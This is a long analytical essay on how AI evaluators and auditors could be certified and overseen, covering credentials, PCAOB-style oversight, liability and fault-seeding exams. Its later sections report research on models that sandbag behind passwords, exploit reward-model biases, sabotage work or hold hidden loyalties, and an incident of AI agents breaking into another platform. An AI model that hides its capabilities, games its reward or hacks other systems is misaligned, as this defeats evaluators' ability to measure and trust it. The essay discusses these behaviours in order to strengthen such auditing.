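| GIAC GOAA | None listed | 56 questions, some hands-on, 2 hours | Yes, mostly using AI to attack other systems | 4 years | Yes, through SANS | Not stated |
| OffSec OSAI | None listed; security experience advised | 24-hour practical, then a report | Yes, including AI systems | Never, but OSAI+ lasts 3 years | Yes | Not stated |
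| CompTIA SecAI+ | None; 3–4 years in IT advised | Up to 60 questions, some practical, 1 hour | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Learn Prompting AIRTP+ | None listed | Not stated | Not stated | 1 year | Yes | Not stated |
| TRECCERT ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | None listed | Online, supervised remotely | Not stated | Must recertify; interval not stated | Not stated | Yes |

Holders renew these credentials mostly through further study. O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in an American government database of occupations, records that AAIA holders renew every three years without another examination. ISACA asks them to complete ten hours of study on AI each year.

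Groves and colleagues report that two smaller organisations, ForHumanity and BABL AI, train AI auditors and certify them under their own programmes. In early 2026 BABL AI also announced a five-week course in testing and red-teaming for about 30 people, which it planned to turn into a certification later in the year. Werner (2026), in *AI Test, Evaluation, and Red Teaming*, explains that the company kept meeting professionals who understood governance but could not design a test plan, carry it out and interpret the results. BABL AI has a commercial interest in describing this gap, but its account is largely consistent with the table.

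### A knowledge test: the AIGP

IAPP counts 85 of the AIGP's 100 questions towards the score. Issuers usually include unscored questions to try them out. The study guide contains three sample questions. One asks what makes an AI system explainable, and the answer is that people can understand its input, output and functioning. Another asks for the main purpose of an AI impact assessment, which is to understand the system's possible benefits and harms. The third asks candidates to pick three of five things to monitor after a model's release, including data drift (a change over time in the data the model receives).

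The third question is the hardest to guess. A random answer has a one in ten chance of being right, because there are ten ways to choose three items from five and the IAPP gives no partial credit.

This knowledge has some value. An evaluator who had never heard of data drift might not ask whether next year's colonoscopy reports will resemble last year's. But a candidate can know the term without being able to measure drift, choose a sample size, or notice that a correct recommendation was based on a wrong polyp count.

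The IAPP takes more care over its questions than this criticism might suggest. It surveys practitioners to decide what to cover, tests the examination before setting a pass mark, and adjusts scores so that a harder version is no harder to pass. IAPP's *Certification FAQs* says that its course developers and instructors cannot see the examinations. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) has accredited four of the association's privacy credentials but not the AIGP. IAPP (2025) says in its candidate handbook that the AIGP follows the same policies.

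The handbook also states that the AIGP shows its holder "can ensure safety and trust" in the development and deployment of AI. An exam of 100 multiple-choice questions cannot show that someone can do this. The study guide's description, "a fundamental understanding of AI governance", is much easier to defend.

The IAPP changes 10% to 15% of an examination's content each year. After two years, when a holder renews, 20% to 30% of the content will be new if the changes fall on different parts. However, holders renew with study credits rather than by retaking the examination.

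One surprising condition is that everyone who sits the examination must agree not to "create or contribute to" competing certification efforts for three years. The clause is probably meant to stop people from copying the questions, but a separate promise of confidentiality already covers that. Read literally, it would stop an experienced evaluator who took the AIGP from helping to build a better examination. This fits the incentive to limit competition that Stigler described, although the IAPP is a non-profit body and I know of no evidence that it has enforced the clause.

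### A practical test: the OSAI

The examination for the OffSec AI Red Teamer (OSAI) simulates an attack on a company network that uses AI. OffSec gives candidates 24 hours to break into the network and another 24 to submit a report. Six of the ten machines form two chains of three, and a candidate who gets through either chain reaches the server that controls the network. A seventh target is separate from the chains, and two machines have no deliberate weakness.

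A conventional machine in a chain is worth 10 points and an AI-focused one 15. The separate target, also AI-focused, is worth 15 and the controlling server 5. The total comes to 100 only if four of the six machines in the chains are AI-focused. The pass mark is 75. A candidate who broke into only three of the five AI-focused machines would score at most 70, so nobody can pass on conventional hacking skills alone.

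The report must also let a competent reader repeat every attack step by step, and OffSec can award zero points for poor documentation. An employer can therefore learn from an OSAI that its holder produced working attacks on AI systems and documented them properly. Most of the British testing firms that Knowles and colleagues interviewed did not give clients step-by-step proof of this kind.

It is harder to tell how much of the work the holder did. OffSec allows any tool and strongly encourages candidates to use AI at every stage. This is realistic, but it makes the exam easier as AI models improve. Suppose a weak candidate only runs an AI agent, which has a 50% chance of breaking into each AI-focused machine, independently of the others. The agent will break into at least the required four 19% of the time. If its chance on each machine rises to 80%, that figure rises to 74%. The candidate's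 own skill is the same in both cases, so OffSec will have to keep making the targets harder or start asking candidates to explain their results.

Including two machines without weaknesses is a good idea that OffSec could extend. Candidates who cannot tell when to stop waste time on them, but the examination guide mentions no penalty for reporting a weakness that isn't there. AI agents submitted many false findings in Lin and colleagues' experiment, so deducting points for false findings would make a pass more informative.

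The hospital would learn little from an OSAI about whether Helen could check medical summaries. The examination tests whether candidates can break into computers through their AI components, not whether they can estimate an error rate, agree a scope with a client, or judge whether a chatbot's advice could hurt someone.

### Auditors of management systems

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to manage AI. An auditor might check that a hospital has a procedure for testing its summarising tool and has assigned somebody to follow it. This check is useful, but the hospital could pass it with a tool that makes mistakes every day.

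One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the standard's criteria with very little work or an enormous amount. Other interviewees criticised standards that require only that a process exists. Any certificate for auditing against such a standard has the same weakness, because even an excellent auditor has to pass a company that has done the minimum.

ANAB's accreditation of TRECCERT covers how it designs and runs its certification, including whether the examination reflects an analysis of the job. TRECCERT says its scheme is the first in the world for ISO/IEC 42001 to receive such recognition. It is the only credential in the table with confirmed accreditation, but it is for people who examine an organisation's procedures, so the hospital would still need someone to test the tool.

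ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard published in 2025, requires bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 to use auditors who understand both AI and auditing. Each certification body is responsible for assessing its own auditors, so an auditor does not necessarily need a personal certificate like TRECCERT's.

### Missing pass rates

In their descriptions of these AI credentials, the issuers give no pass rates and cite no study of whether holders find more faults than non-holders. Several of the examinations are too new for a long study, but an issuer could publish a pass rate after the first few hundred candidates.

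Other professions publish pass rates. The IIA, which certifies internal auditors, reports rates of 44%, 48% and 56% for the three parts of its main exam. These figures don't prove that the right people pass, but a sudden jump would prompt questions about leaked answers or an easier exam.

A small study of whether the certificate identifies better testers would not be expensive. OffSec, for example, could give the same AI system, with 20 planted faults, to 50 certificate holders and 50 similar testers without the certificate. If holders found 14 faults on average and the others found 9, employers would have a good reason to prefer holders. If both groups averaged 11, the certificate would not help employers choose between testers with similar backgrounds.

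### What practitioners want

Nearly all of the 15 people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed between November 2024 and February 2025 thought some form of certification or accreditation would help. They agreed on the broad skills the work requires, but not on how to apply them or who should certify people. Many suggested their own organisation for the role. Most wanted a government or national accreditation scheme to back the certifier, and one proposed UKAS for the British industry.

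Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and some of the interviewees were involved in certification. Their self-interest is still informative, because if several organisations each believe they should set the examination, the likely result is several competing certificates. In Strausz's model, competition makes it harder for a certifier to stay honest. One interviewee already found it hard to tell which certificates implied real capability and which "just look nice".

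Another pointed out that many experienced people "don't need another certification". Groves and colleagues infer that a certificate could then become a sign of inexperience, because mostly newcomers would get one. This is plausible, and the Bayes calculation shows how it could happen even with a good examination, but it depends on what the certificate requires. A 24-hour practical examination may attract experienced testers who would never sit a multiple-choice paper.

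Groves and colleagues recommend covering the range of skills with modular certification, in which a person can add separate tracks over a career. One interviewee suggested tracks for technical testing, risk management and law. Other interviewees stressed differences between systems, and one estimated that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

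Modules also reduce the number of examinations and give each one more candidates. Suppose an issuer wants to cover three skills, three kinds of AI system and three industries. A separate examination for every combination would mean 27 examinations, and 1,000 candidates a year would leave each with about 37, too few for a dependable check on its quality. With nine modules, of which each candidate takes three, the average module would have about 333 candidates. But passing three modules doesn't show that someone can combine the skills, for example by turning a legal requirement into a test. An issuer could add a final case study to assess this.

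### Whether to start with an imperfect credential

The interviewees disagreed about whether imperfect standards are better than none. Their main example was New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors must calculate an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. A tool that picked applicants at random would do well on this measure but be useless to an employer. Some interviewees still saw the law as a meaningful step because it made audits normal. Others feared that adopting weak standards, even temporarily, would reduce auditing to symbolic compliance and damage the profession's credibility.

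Much of this argument also applies to credentials. In the earlier example, an examination with a false-pass rate of 60% still raised the hospital's confidence in a candidate from 40% to 50%. An issuer also needs real candidates to discover which questions separate good evaluators from weak ones, so one that waited for a perfect examination would never offer it. A newcomer with no reputation also has few other ways to show a client what she knows.

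However, a weak certificate can be hard to replace once employers recognize it, as the Certified Ethical Hacker's popularity in job advertisements suggests. Groves and colleagues also warn that someone with a general certificate might feel qualified to assess a system in an industry they don't understand, and wrongly declare it safe. Clients who can't judge that verdict themselves are the most likely to rely on it.

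The case for starting early is stronger while credentials remain voluntary and buyers treat them as narrow evidence. A hospital that treats an OSAI as evidence of some skill at breaking into AI systems loses little if the examination turns out to be flawed. The risk is much greater if a health ministry requires the AIGP in its contracts for testing medical AI. The ministry would then accept people who had learned the vocabulary in 30 hours but reject a tester with ten years' experience and no certificate.

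## Who would accredit, assign and discipline AI evaluators

Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but nobody has said what would qualify a person or firm to do the work. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made the promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, the company monitors what its models can do and keeps them from hacking other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls. Fourth, a committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

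The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation, with a vague reference to future laws.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed with the government's AI task force on 3 December. Each company must hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 but has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for its controls in place, so the auditor may arrive before there is a standard to audit against. There is no deadline for finishing the audit.

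The job is also unclear. The accord describes somebody who assesses whether a company's controls work. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes somebody who will "monitor model safety". An auditor of company practice could fit the first description and a team of red-teamers could fit the second, but their skills are quite different.

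Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might help design a company's controls and then give them a favourable report. The December timetable makes this more likely, because a company that has just hired an auditor and still has a month to write its standards may well ask the auditor for help.

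### What the law asks of evaluators

Governments have wanted qualified AI auditors for some time. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, listed auditor certification among the parts of the field that needed development. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries now want compulsory audits, while lawmakers are still learning what the job involves.

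The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is more specific than the accord. Companies that follow its safety chapter must bring in independent evaluators for any model that could cause very serious harm, unless it is no riskier than one that has already passed. The evaluators need significant expertise in the particular risk, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets.

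This is a reasonable description of a good evaluator, but the code names no examination or register, so the company decides who fits the description. The drafters evidently expected a shortage of evaluators, since a company may go ahead without an outside one if it searches early and finds nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

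American states have mostly asked for disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, but does not require developers to use any. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the state's legislature passed a newer bill in 2026, SB 813, which provides for certifying independent AI verifiers by 2028.

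The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would introduce audits and transparency reports for the most advanced developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It had not become law by early December (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, created demand for auditors without requiring them to have any qualifications. The city has enforced it since July 2023, and a tool's latest audit must be less than a year old. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not be employed by the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

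The impact ratio is simple to calculate. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 40 men and 15 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. Under an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

Anyone with a spreadsheet can do this calculation. A competent auditor would add that even if the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. The law doesn't require auditors to report this, so an employer gains little by paying for a better one.

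Compliance has been poor too. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition, but outsiders could not tell which. In 2025 the New York State Comptroller re-examined 32 companies among which the city had found one case of non-compliance, and identified at least 17 possible cases.

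### Four designs

American proposals for outside assessment are now numerous enough to have their own guide, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). The four designs below differ mainly in who chooses the auditor and who can stop a bad auditor from working.

| | Who sets the standards | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can withdraw approval |
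|---|---|---|---|---|
| British consortium | The consortium drafts them | The client | The client | Whoever runs a future register |
| Accreditation with an overseer | The overseer, with final government approval | Probably the developer, on standard terms | Undecided | The overseer |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, under federal oversight | The clearinghouse | Developers, through an opt-in fee | Probably the clearinghouse |
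| AICPA and AIUC | Each body for its own part | The client | The client | State boards for the accountants, AIUC for its own certificate |

The British design starts with individual evaluators. The UK government also considered certifying methods and accrediting firms, but thought the market too young for either. It worried that certifying a method might suggest that experts agreed on it when they did not. It also thought that auditing, which is relatively mature, could be the first specialism to get its own certification.

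Ministers announced the consortium in June 2026. BCS leads it, and its members include UKAS, the national accreditation body, and BSI, the national standards body. The other institutional members are the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society. Two independent experts are also members, and the trade association techUK leads an industry advisory group.

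In its first year the consortium is supposed to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow the code. It will also set out what information evaluators need from clients, and make recommendations on international compatibility and on how the profession should develop. The first-year plan does not include an examination. The consortium is based on a ministerial decision rather than an Act of Parliament, so a new government could drop the project without a vote.

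In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) focus more on the firms that audit the most advanced developers. They want the field to set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialisms. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" above it, modelled on the body that oversees American financial auditors. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke a firm's accreditation.

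They also propose four assurance levels for the audits themselves. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the whole company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. These levels would help readers a good deal, because a highly accredited firm can still carry out a shallow audit.

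Brundage and colleagues leave open who should pay auditors. They want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and an urgent search for alternatives to payment by the audited company.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Developers would no longer choose their own auditors, a power that seems to have caused much of the damage under the old system in Gujarat. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its auditor's findings might leave. The clearinghouse would need to offer a benefit that only members could get, such as access to government contracts.

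Clients can already buy a joint service from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that insures and certifies AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's security and related controls, with AIUC-1, a certificate based on technical tests of AI agents. Desai notes that the tests are repeated every quarter, which is much more frequent than the three-year cycle of most personal credentials. However, the client picks the auditor and has considerable influence over which systems the examination covers.

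Only accounting firms can issue SOC 2 reports. The state that licenses an accountant can revoke the licence, and other accountants review each firm's work every three years. The firm under review normally chooses its reviewer, so the review has the same conflict of interest that it is supposed to address.

### The overseer of financial auditors

Brundage and colleagues model their overseer on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the board in 2002, after Enron and WorldCom published false accounts, to replace a system in which auditors largely policed themselves. It is a non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory levy.

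The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of each firm's audits, mostly risky ones, and concentrate on the hardest parts. They read the working papers, question the team and decide whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. The published report lists the audits that fell short without naming the clients. The PCAOB publishes its criticisms of how the firm manages quality only if the firm doesn't fix the problems within a year.

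When an inspection or tip reveals something serious, the PCAOB can open an investigation. It can fine firms and individuals, bar people from the work and revoke a firm's registration. Those it punishes can appeal to the SEC.

Inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates are high, even for audits chosen mostly for their risk. Some evidence also suggests that inspections improve audits. China and several other countries long refused to let the PCAOB inspect firms on their territory, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux was able to compare inspected and uninspected auditors of foreign companies listed in America. His 2016 study found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and reported a greater number of serious weaknesses in clients' controls.

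Critics say the PCAOB punishes too little. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 seriously defective audits by the four largest American firms in the PCAOB's first 16 years. In that time, the PCAOB brought 18 cases against those firms or their staff and imposed fines totaling $6.5 million. Fines have risen since, but the early ones were too small to deter skimping. Suppose a firm saves $500,000 by skimping on an audit, inspectors look at one audit in ten, and they recognise half of the bad ones. The firm then has a 5% chance of getting caught, so only a penalty above $10 million would make skimping unprofitable.

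KPMG hired former PCAOB staff, who obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect. People at KPMG then improved the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG's 2019 settlement covered both this and cheating on internal tests.

Other critics consider the PCAOB unnecessary. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have moved the board's work into the SEC, but the provision was removed in the Senate.

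The PCAOB inspects only a sample of audits because its firms audit thousands of companies. An AI overseer could inspect every audit, since six developers with one audit a year each would produce only six. In the example above, this would raise the chance of getting caught to 50%, and a penalty of just over $1 million would be enough.

It would also lack two things that the PCAOB relies on: detailed written standards to compare an auditor's work with, and personal credentials already held by the people whose work it inspects. An American accountant passes a national examination and gets a state licence, the firm registers with the PCAOB, and the PCAOB inspects the firm's audits. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on the firm and its audits, whereas the British consortium has begun with the person. The two designs could fit together fairly well, but neither country has plans to combine them.

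### One bad audit under each design

Suppose an AI developer hires Fenwick Testing to check whether its controls would stop its agents from breaking into other companies' computers. The contract brings in 40% of Fenwick's income for the year. Helen Marsh, an evaluator at Fenwick, notices that the logs from the developer's research cluster have a gap of two days. The developer says the gap is irrelevant, and Fenwick's director removes the mention of it from the report, which concludes that the controls work. Three months later an agent on that cluster breaks into another company's servers.

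Under the accord alone, the report would go to the developer's board committee, and nobody outside the company would have to see it. After the break-in, the developer could dismiss Fenwick or hire it again, and Fenwick could sell the same service to the other five signatories.

The British design would give Helen something to cite when she objected. A code of ethics would presumably forbid leaving out a material finding, and guidance on information access might tell developers to expect requests for complete logs. If the director belonged to the register, Helen could also make a complaint. But the developer would face no penalty, and because the register is voluntary, a director who was struck off could keep working.

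With an overseer, an inspector could read Fenwick's working papers, find Helen's note about the gap and revoke the firm's accreditation. The report would also have carried an assurance level, so readers would know how far Fenwick had relied on the developer's word. This depends on the note surviving. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026), Germer argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The same applies to auditors. If Fenwick could rewrite its file after the break-in, as KPMG did before its inspections, the inspector might find nothing wrong.

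The clearinghouse would act earlier, by giving the director much less reason to remove the finding, because the developer could not reward Fenwick with another contract or punish it by going elsewhere. But assignment would not have helped if Helen had overlooked the gap. To catch that kind of mistake, the clearinghouse would also need backchecks, as in Gujarat.

Under the market design, quarterly tests would provide another chance to notice the missing logs before the break-in. But clients mostly buy these services to reassure their own customers, so the tests might cover only the agents those customers use and leave out the research cluster. If AIUC had insured the developer against this kind of accident, it would have to pay the claim. An insurer therefore has a strong reason to want accurate tests, while the developer and Fenwick do not. But it also earns money from selling certificates,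 which will conflict with its interest in accuracy whenever a stricter test would drive customers away.

### Too few auditors

All four designs depend on having enough good evaluators. British firms have already told the government that they struggle to find people with the full range of skills, and AI developers can pay experienced testers far more than small audit firms can.

Auditing the most advanced developers would take a manageable number of people. If each of the six signatories needed ten people for three months a year, the total would be 15 person-years. The independence rules would shrink the pool of auditors, though. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. If 100 people could lead such an audit and 60 of them had worked for a developer in the past two years, a two-year cooling-off period would leave 40. A milder rule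 might bar people only from auditing their former employer, which would keep most of the 100 available.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest consortia and subcontracting, so that no firm needs every kind of expertise. Desai similarly wants both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and says neither background qualifies a person to assess everything.

Having few firms also makes them harder to discipline. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large firms were left to audit most big American companies, and regulators have since had good reason to avoid destroying another. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, an overseer would hesitate to close one. It would need smaller penalties, such as barring the director while letting the firm's other evaluators continue.

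### Who writes the rules

Many of the people who want rules for AI auditors would earn money from them. Schellman sells the accredited services that Desai recommends. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) discloses this interest in its title, and argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't." This is Akerlof's argument from the seller's side, and it is correct even though it suits the seller. By Stigler's argument, the same sellers also gain if the rules keep out newcomers.

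The authorship of *Frontier AI Auditing* raises a similar question. Some authors work for METR and Apollo, which evaluate models, and others for AIUC and UL Solutions, which sell certification. The paper says that its authors' employers do not necessarily endorse it. AVERI, the organisation behind the paper, performs no audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. In Britain, BCS called for AI assurance professionals to register before the government chose it to lead the consortium. BSI, another consortium member, sells a service that audits algorithms.

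Excluding all these organisations would leave the rules to people who have never evaluated a model. A better remedy is to let practitioners draft the technical standards while outsiders control admission and discipline. CREST let its member companies elect the people who decided NCC Group's case, and critics never accepted the result. The British consortium has some protection, because the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute have less to gain from a barrier to entry than the testing firms. But nobody has yet said who would hear complaints.

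Developers could have even more influence than auditors. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verifiers, welcomes the support that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now give the idea. Their support makes a scheme easier to start, but they are also clients, and the scheme would have to be able to act against their wishes. An evaluator can depend on a developer's money even when it charges no fee. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. The work used about $400,000 of AI processing, according to Stan, and ran on credits that OpenAI paid for. A levy like the PCAOB's could pay such bills without letting the developer limit their size.

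### Who is liable

If Fenwick's report was wrong, the company whose servers the agent attacked might sue Fenwick as well as the developer. A firm of ten people could not pay the damages from a serious accident, and insurers may refuse to cover them. Fear of lawsuits could drive away careful firms first, since they understand the risks best.

Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend targeted "safe harbours" to protect good-faith auditors and researchers who follow established practice. They also want governments to settle which AI risks insurance covers. The danger is that the protection spreads to developers. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers certified by an approved verifier a defence against some injury lawsuits. Such a rule would give developers a reason to choose the most lenient verifier, and victims would bear the harm from a bad audit. The Center for Democracy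 and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could protect AI companies more than people.

A narrower rule could protect the auditor without changing the developer's liability. It might stop a developer from suing Helen for reporting the missing logs to a regulator. That protection would have helped the monitor in the Ketek trial. But Fenwick should remain liable for deliberately removing her finding, because that was not done in good faith.

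Some critics would rely on courts and regulators more than on auditors. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who told NPR that reducing AI's harms requires strong legal liability and regulation. Audits and lawsuits can also support each other. An honest audit report would be useful evidence in court, so developers may press auditors to put as little as possible in their reports.

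### Political control

A government that can remove bad auditors can also remove auditors whose findings it dislikes. The Federation of American Scientists argues that private auditors should do the testing because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse it proposes would accredit those auditors and assign their work under direct government oversight. An administration that wanted a favourable report on one developer, or an unfavourable one on another, could still pressure the clearinghouse.

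The PCAOB's history gives some reason for concern about political pressure. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, after a change of president, and the next one left in 2025 at the request of a new SEC chairman. Neither episode shows that politicians interfered with a particular inspection. An AI overseer would be more exposed to such pressure, because it would supervise audits of a handful of companies that presidents deal with personally.

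Secrecy would make any interference harder to detect. The US government has a framework for evaluating advanced models before their release. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in August that the framework conceals the criteria, the companies covered and the "trusted partners" who take part, so outsiders don't know who the evaluators are. Private auditors chosen by developers could be just as opaque, since the accord does not require the companies to name them.

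A clearinghouse could limit the problem by publishing its list of accredited firms and drawing assignments by lot in public. If it also published its reasons for removing a firm, one that had lost accreditation after an unwelcome report could at least show that those reasons were weak. Reports could stay confidential where they describe weaknesses an attacker might use.

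## What could credibly be certified about an AI evaluator

Any register of AI evaluators will make claims about people, and some are much easier to test than others. Suppose an issuer wants to certify that an evaluator knows experimental design and statistics, can elicit a system's capabilities, finds faults, reports results and their limits accurately, and follows rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An examination can support the first four claims to varying degrees, but it provides very little evidence for the last.

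### Experimental design and statistics

This is the easiest claim to test, because many of the questions have right answers and can be asked in a written exam. Good questions would use arguments that companies have actually made. For example, in May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic that relied on a survey about the use of its models. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other things, it criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

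An examiner could turn this into a question. Suppose a company asks 20 of its staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all 20 say no. A good answer would point out that even if the 20 were a random sample, up to 14% of all staff might say yes (the 95% confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/20)). A better answer would add that the company may have picked the 20, and that a yes-or-no question cannot show whether the model could do half of a junior researcher's job.

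Candidates could prepare by learning to criticize every survey for having a small sample. The examiner can guard against this by including some sound studies and deducting marks from anyone who calls them flawed.

There is little evidence that people who do well on a statistics exam evaluate AI systems better. In factory audits, more training in practical skills was associated with more recorded violations, but that training covered topics such as manipulated payrolls, not statistics. The issuer should therefore claim only that the holder passed a statistics exam.

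### Drawing out what a system can do

A model may do badly on a test because it lacks an ability or because the tester did not know how to bring that ability out. To examine a tester's skill at bringing out abilities, the credential's issuer needs a model whose true ability it already knows.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere have built such models to study "sandbagging", in which a model hides how capable it is (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Some of the models underperformed on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password, so anyone with the password could measure their full ability. The rules required these models to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it.

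Suppose a model answers 40% of an examination's questions correctly as supplied and 70% with the password. A candidate who raises its score to 64% without the password has recovered 24 of the 30 hidden percentage points, or 80%. The issuer could set a pass mark for the share recovered.

A candidate's result would depend heavily on what the candidate was allowed to do. Taylor and colleagues found that clever prompts did not reliably bring out abilities that models were hiding, but that training a model on a single correct answer always did. A candidate who could only send the model messages might fail for that reason alone. Training also raised the scores of some models that were hiding nothing, so recovering an ability this way would not show that the model had been concealing it.

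Candidates could game this test in two obvious ways. They could learn the one technique that works on password-locked models, which Taylor and colleagues warn may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. They could also put hints about the answers in their prompts. Running each candidate's method on new questions would expose the hints, but only testing candidates on a variety of models would help with the first problem.

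Testers can also overstate a model's ability by counting cheating as success, as METR did in its highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The examination should therefore include a task on which the model can get a high score by cheating, and candidates who report that score as the model's ability should fail.

### Blind searches for a planted fault

The third claim, that Helen finds faults, probably matters most to the hospital. Nobody knows how many faults a real system contains, so a tester who finds three may have found all of them or a tenth. Fault seeding avoids this problem because the examiner plants the faults and knows how many there are.

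In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, including Samuel Marks, published an exercise of this kind. According to VentureBeat, they trained a version of Claude to seek high marks from the software that scores its answers instead of doing what users wanted. They taught it 52 invented scoring biases, such as higher marks for recipes that included chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. Four teams then searched for the hidden objective. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a sample of its training data all found it. The fourth could only use the model from outside, and failed despite extensive efforts.

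Access probably made the difference, since training data can contain direct clues to what a model has learned. But four teams is a very small sample. If access were irrelevant and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the fourth team.

Researchers have since run several variations. Taylor and colleagues gave five models, two of which were sandbagging, to a team of three or four people. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked one researcher, helped by an automated agent, to pick out models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its own work. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models and had an AI agent look for them.

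| Exercise | Who searched | Time or attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, first phase | One team | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Sandbagging, second phase (training allowed) | Same team | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |
| Saboteurs | One researcher with an AI agent | 2 hours | 5 of 5 |
| AuditBench, ordinary chat | AI agent | 16 attempts per model | Right behaviour named in 35.5% of attempts |
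| AuditBench, best tool | AI agent | 16 attempts per model | 58.0% |

Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32, so the success with the saboteurs was probably not luck. However, those models did not try to hide what they were doing, and the researcher who caught them does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. The sandbagging team did worse than a coin would on average, even though it had far more time. Other people had designed its models specifically to defeat it, so the result does not show that its members were incompetent. Taylor and colleagues point out that ten models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

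An issuer has to get the difficulty of the tasks right before it can learn anything about the candidates.

### Fault seeding as an examination

Suppose the issuer has found tasks of suitable difficulty, each consisting of an AI system with one planted fault. If a candidate finds each fault with probability p, independently of the others, her chance of finding at least m out of n is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = m to n

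where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from n. The table gives the results for two examinations that both require 70%.

| Share of such faults the candidate finds | 10 tasks, pass mark 7 | 20 tasks, pass mark 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% pass | 91% pass |
| 65% | 51% pass | 42% pass |
| 50% | 17% pass | 6% pass |

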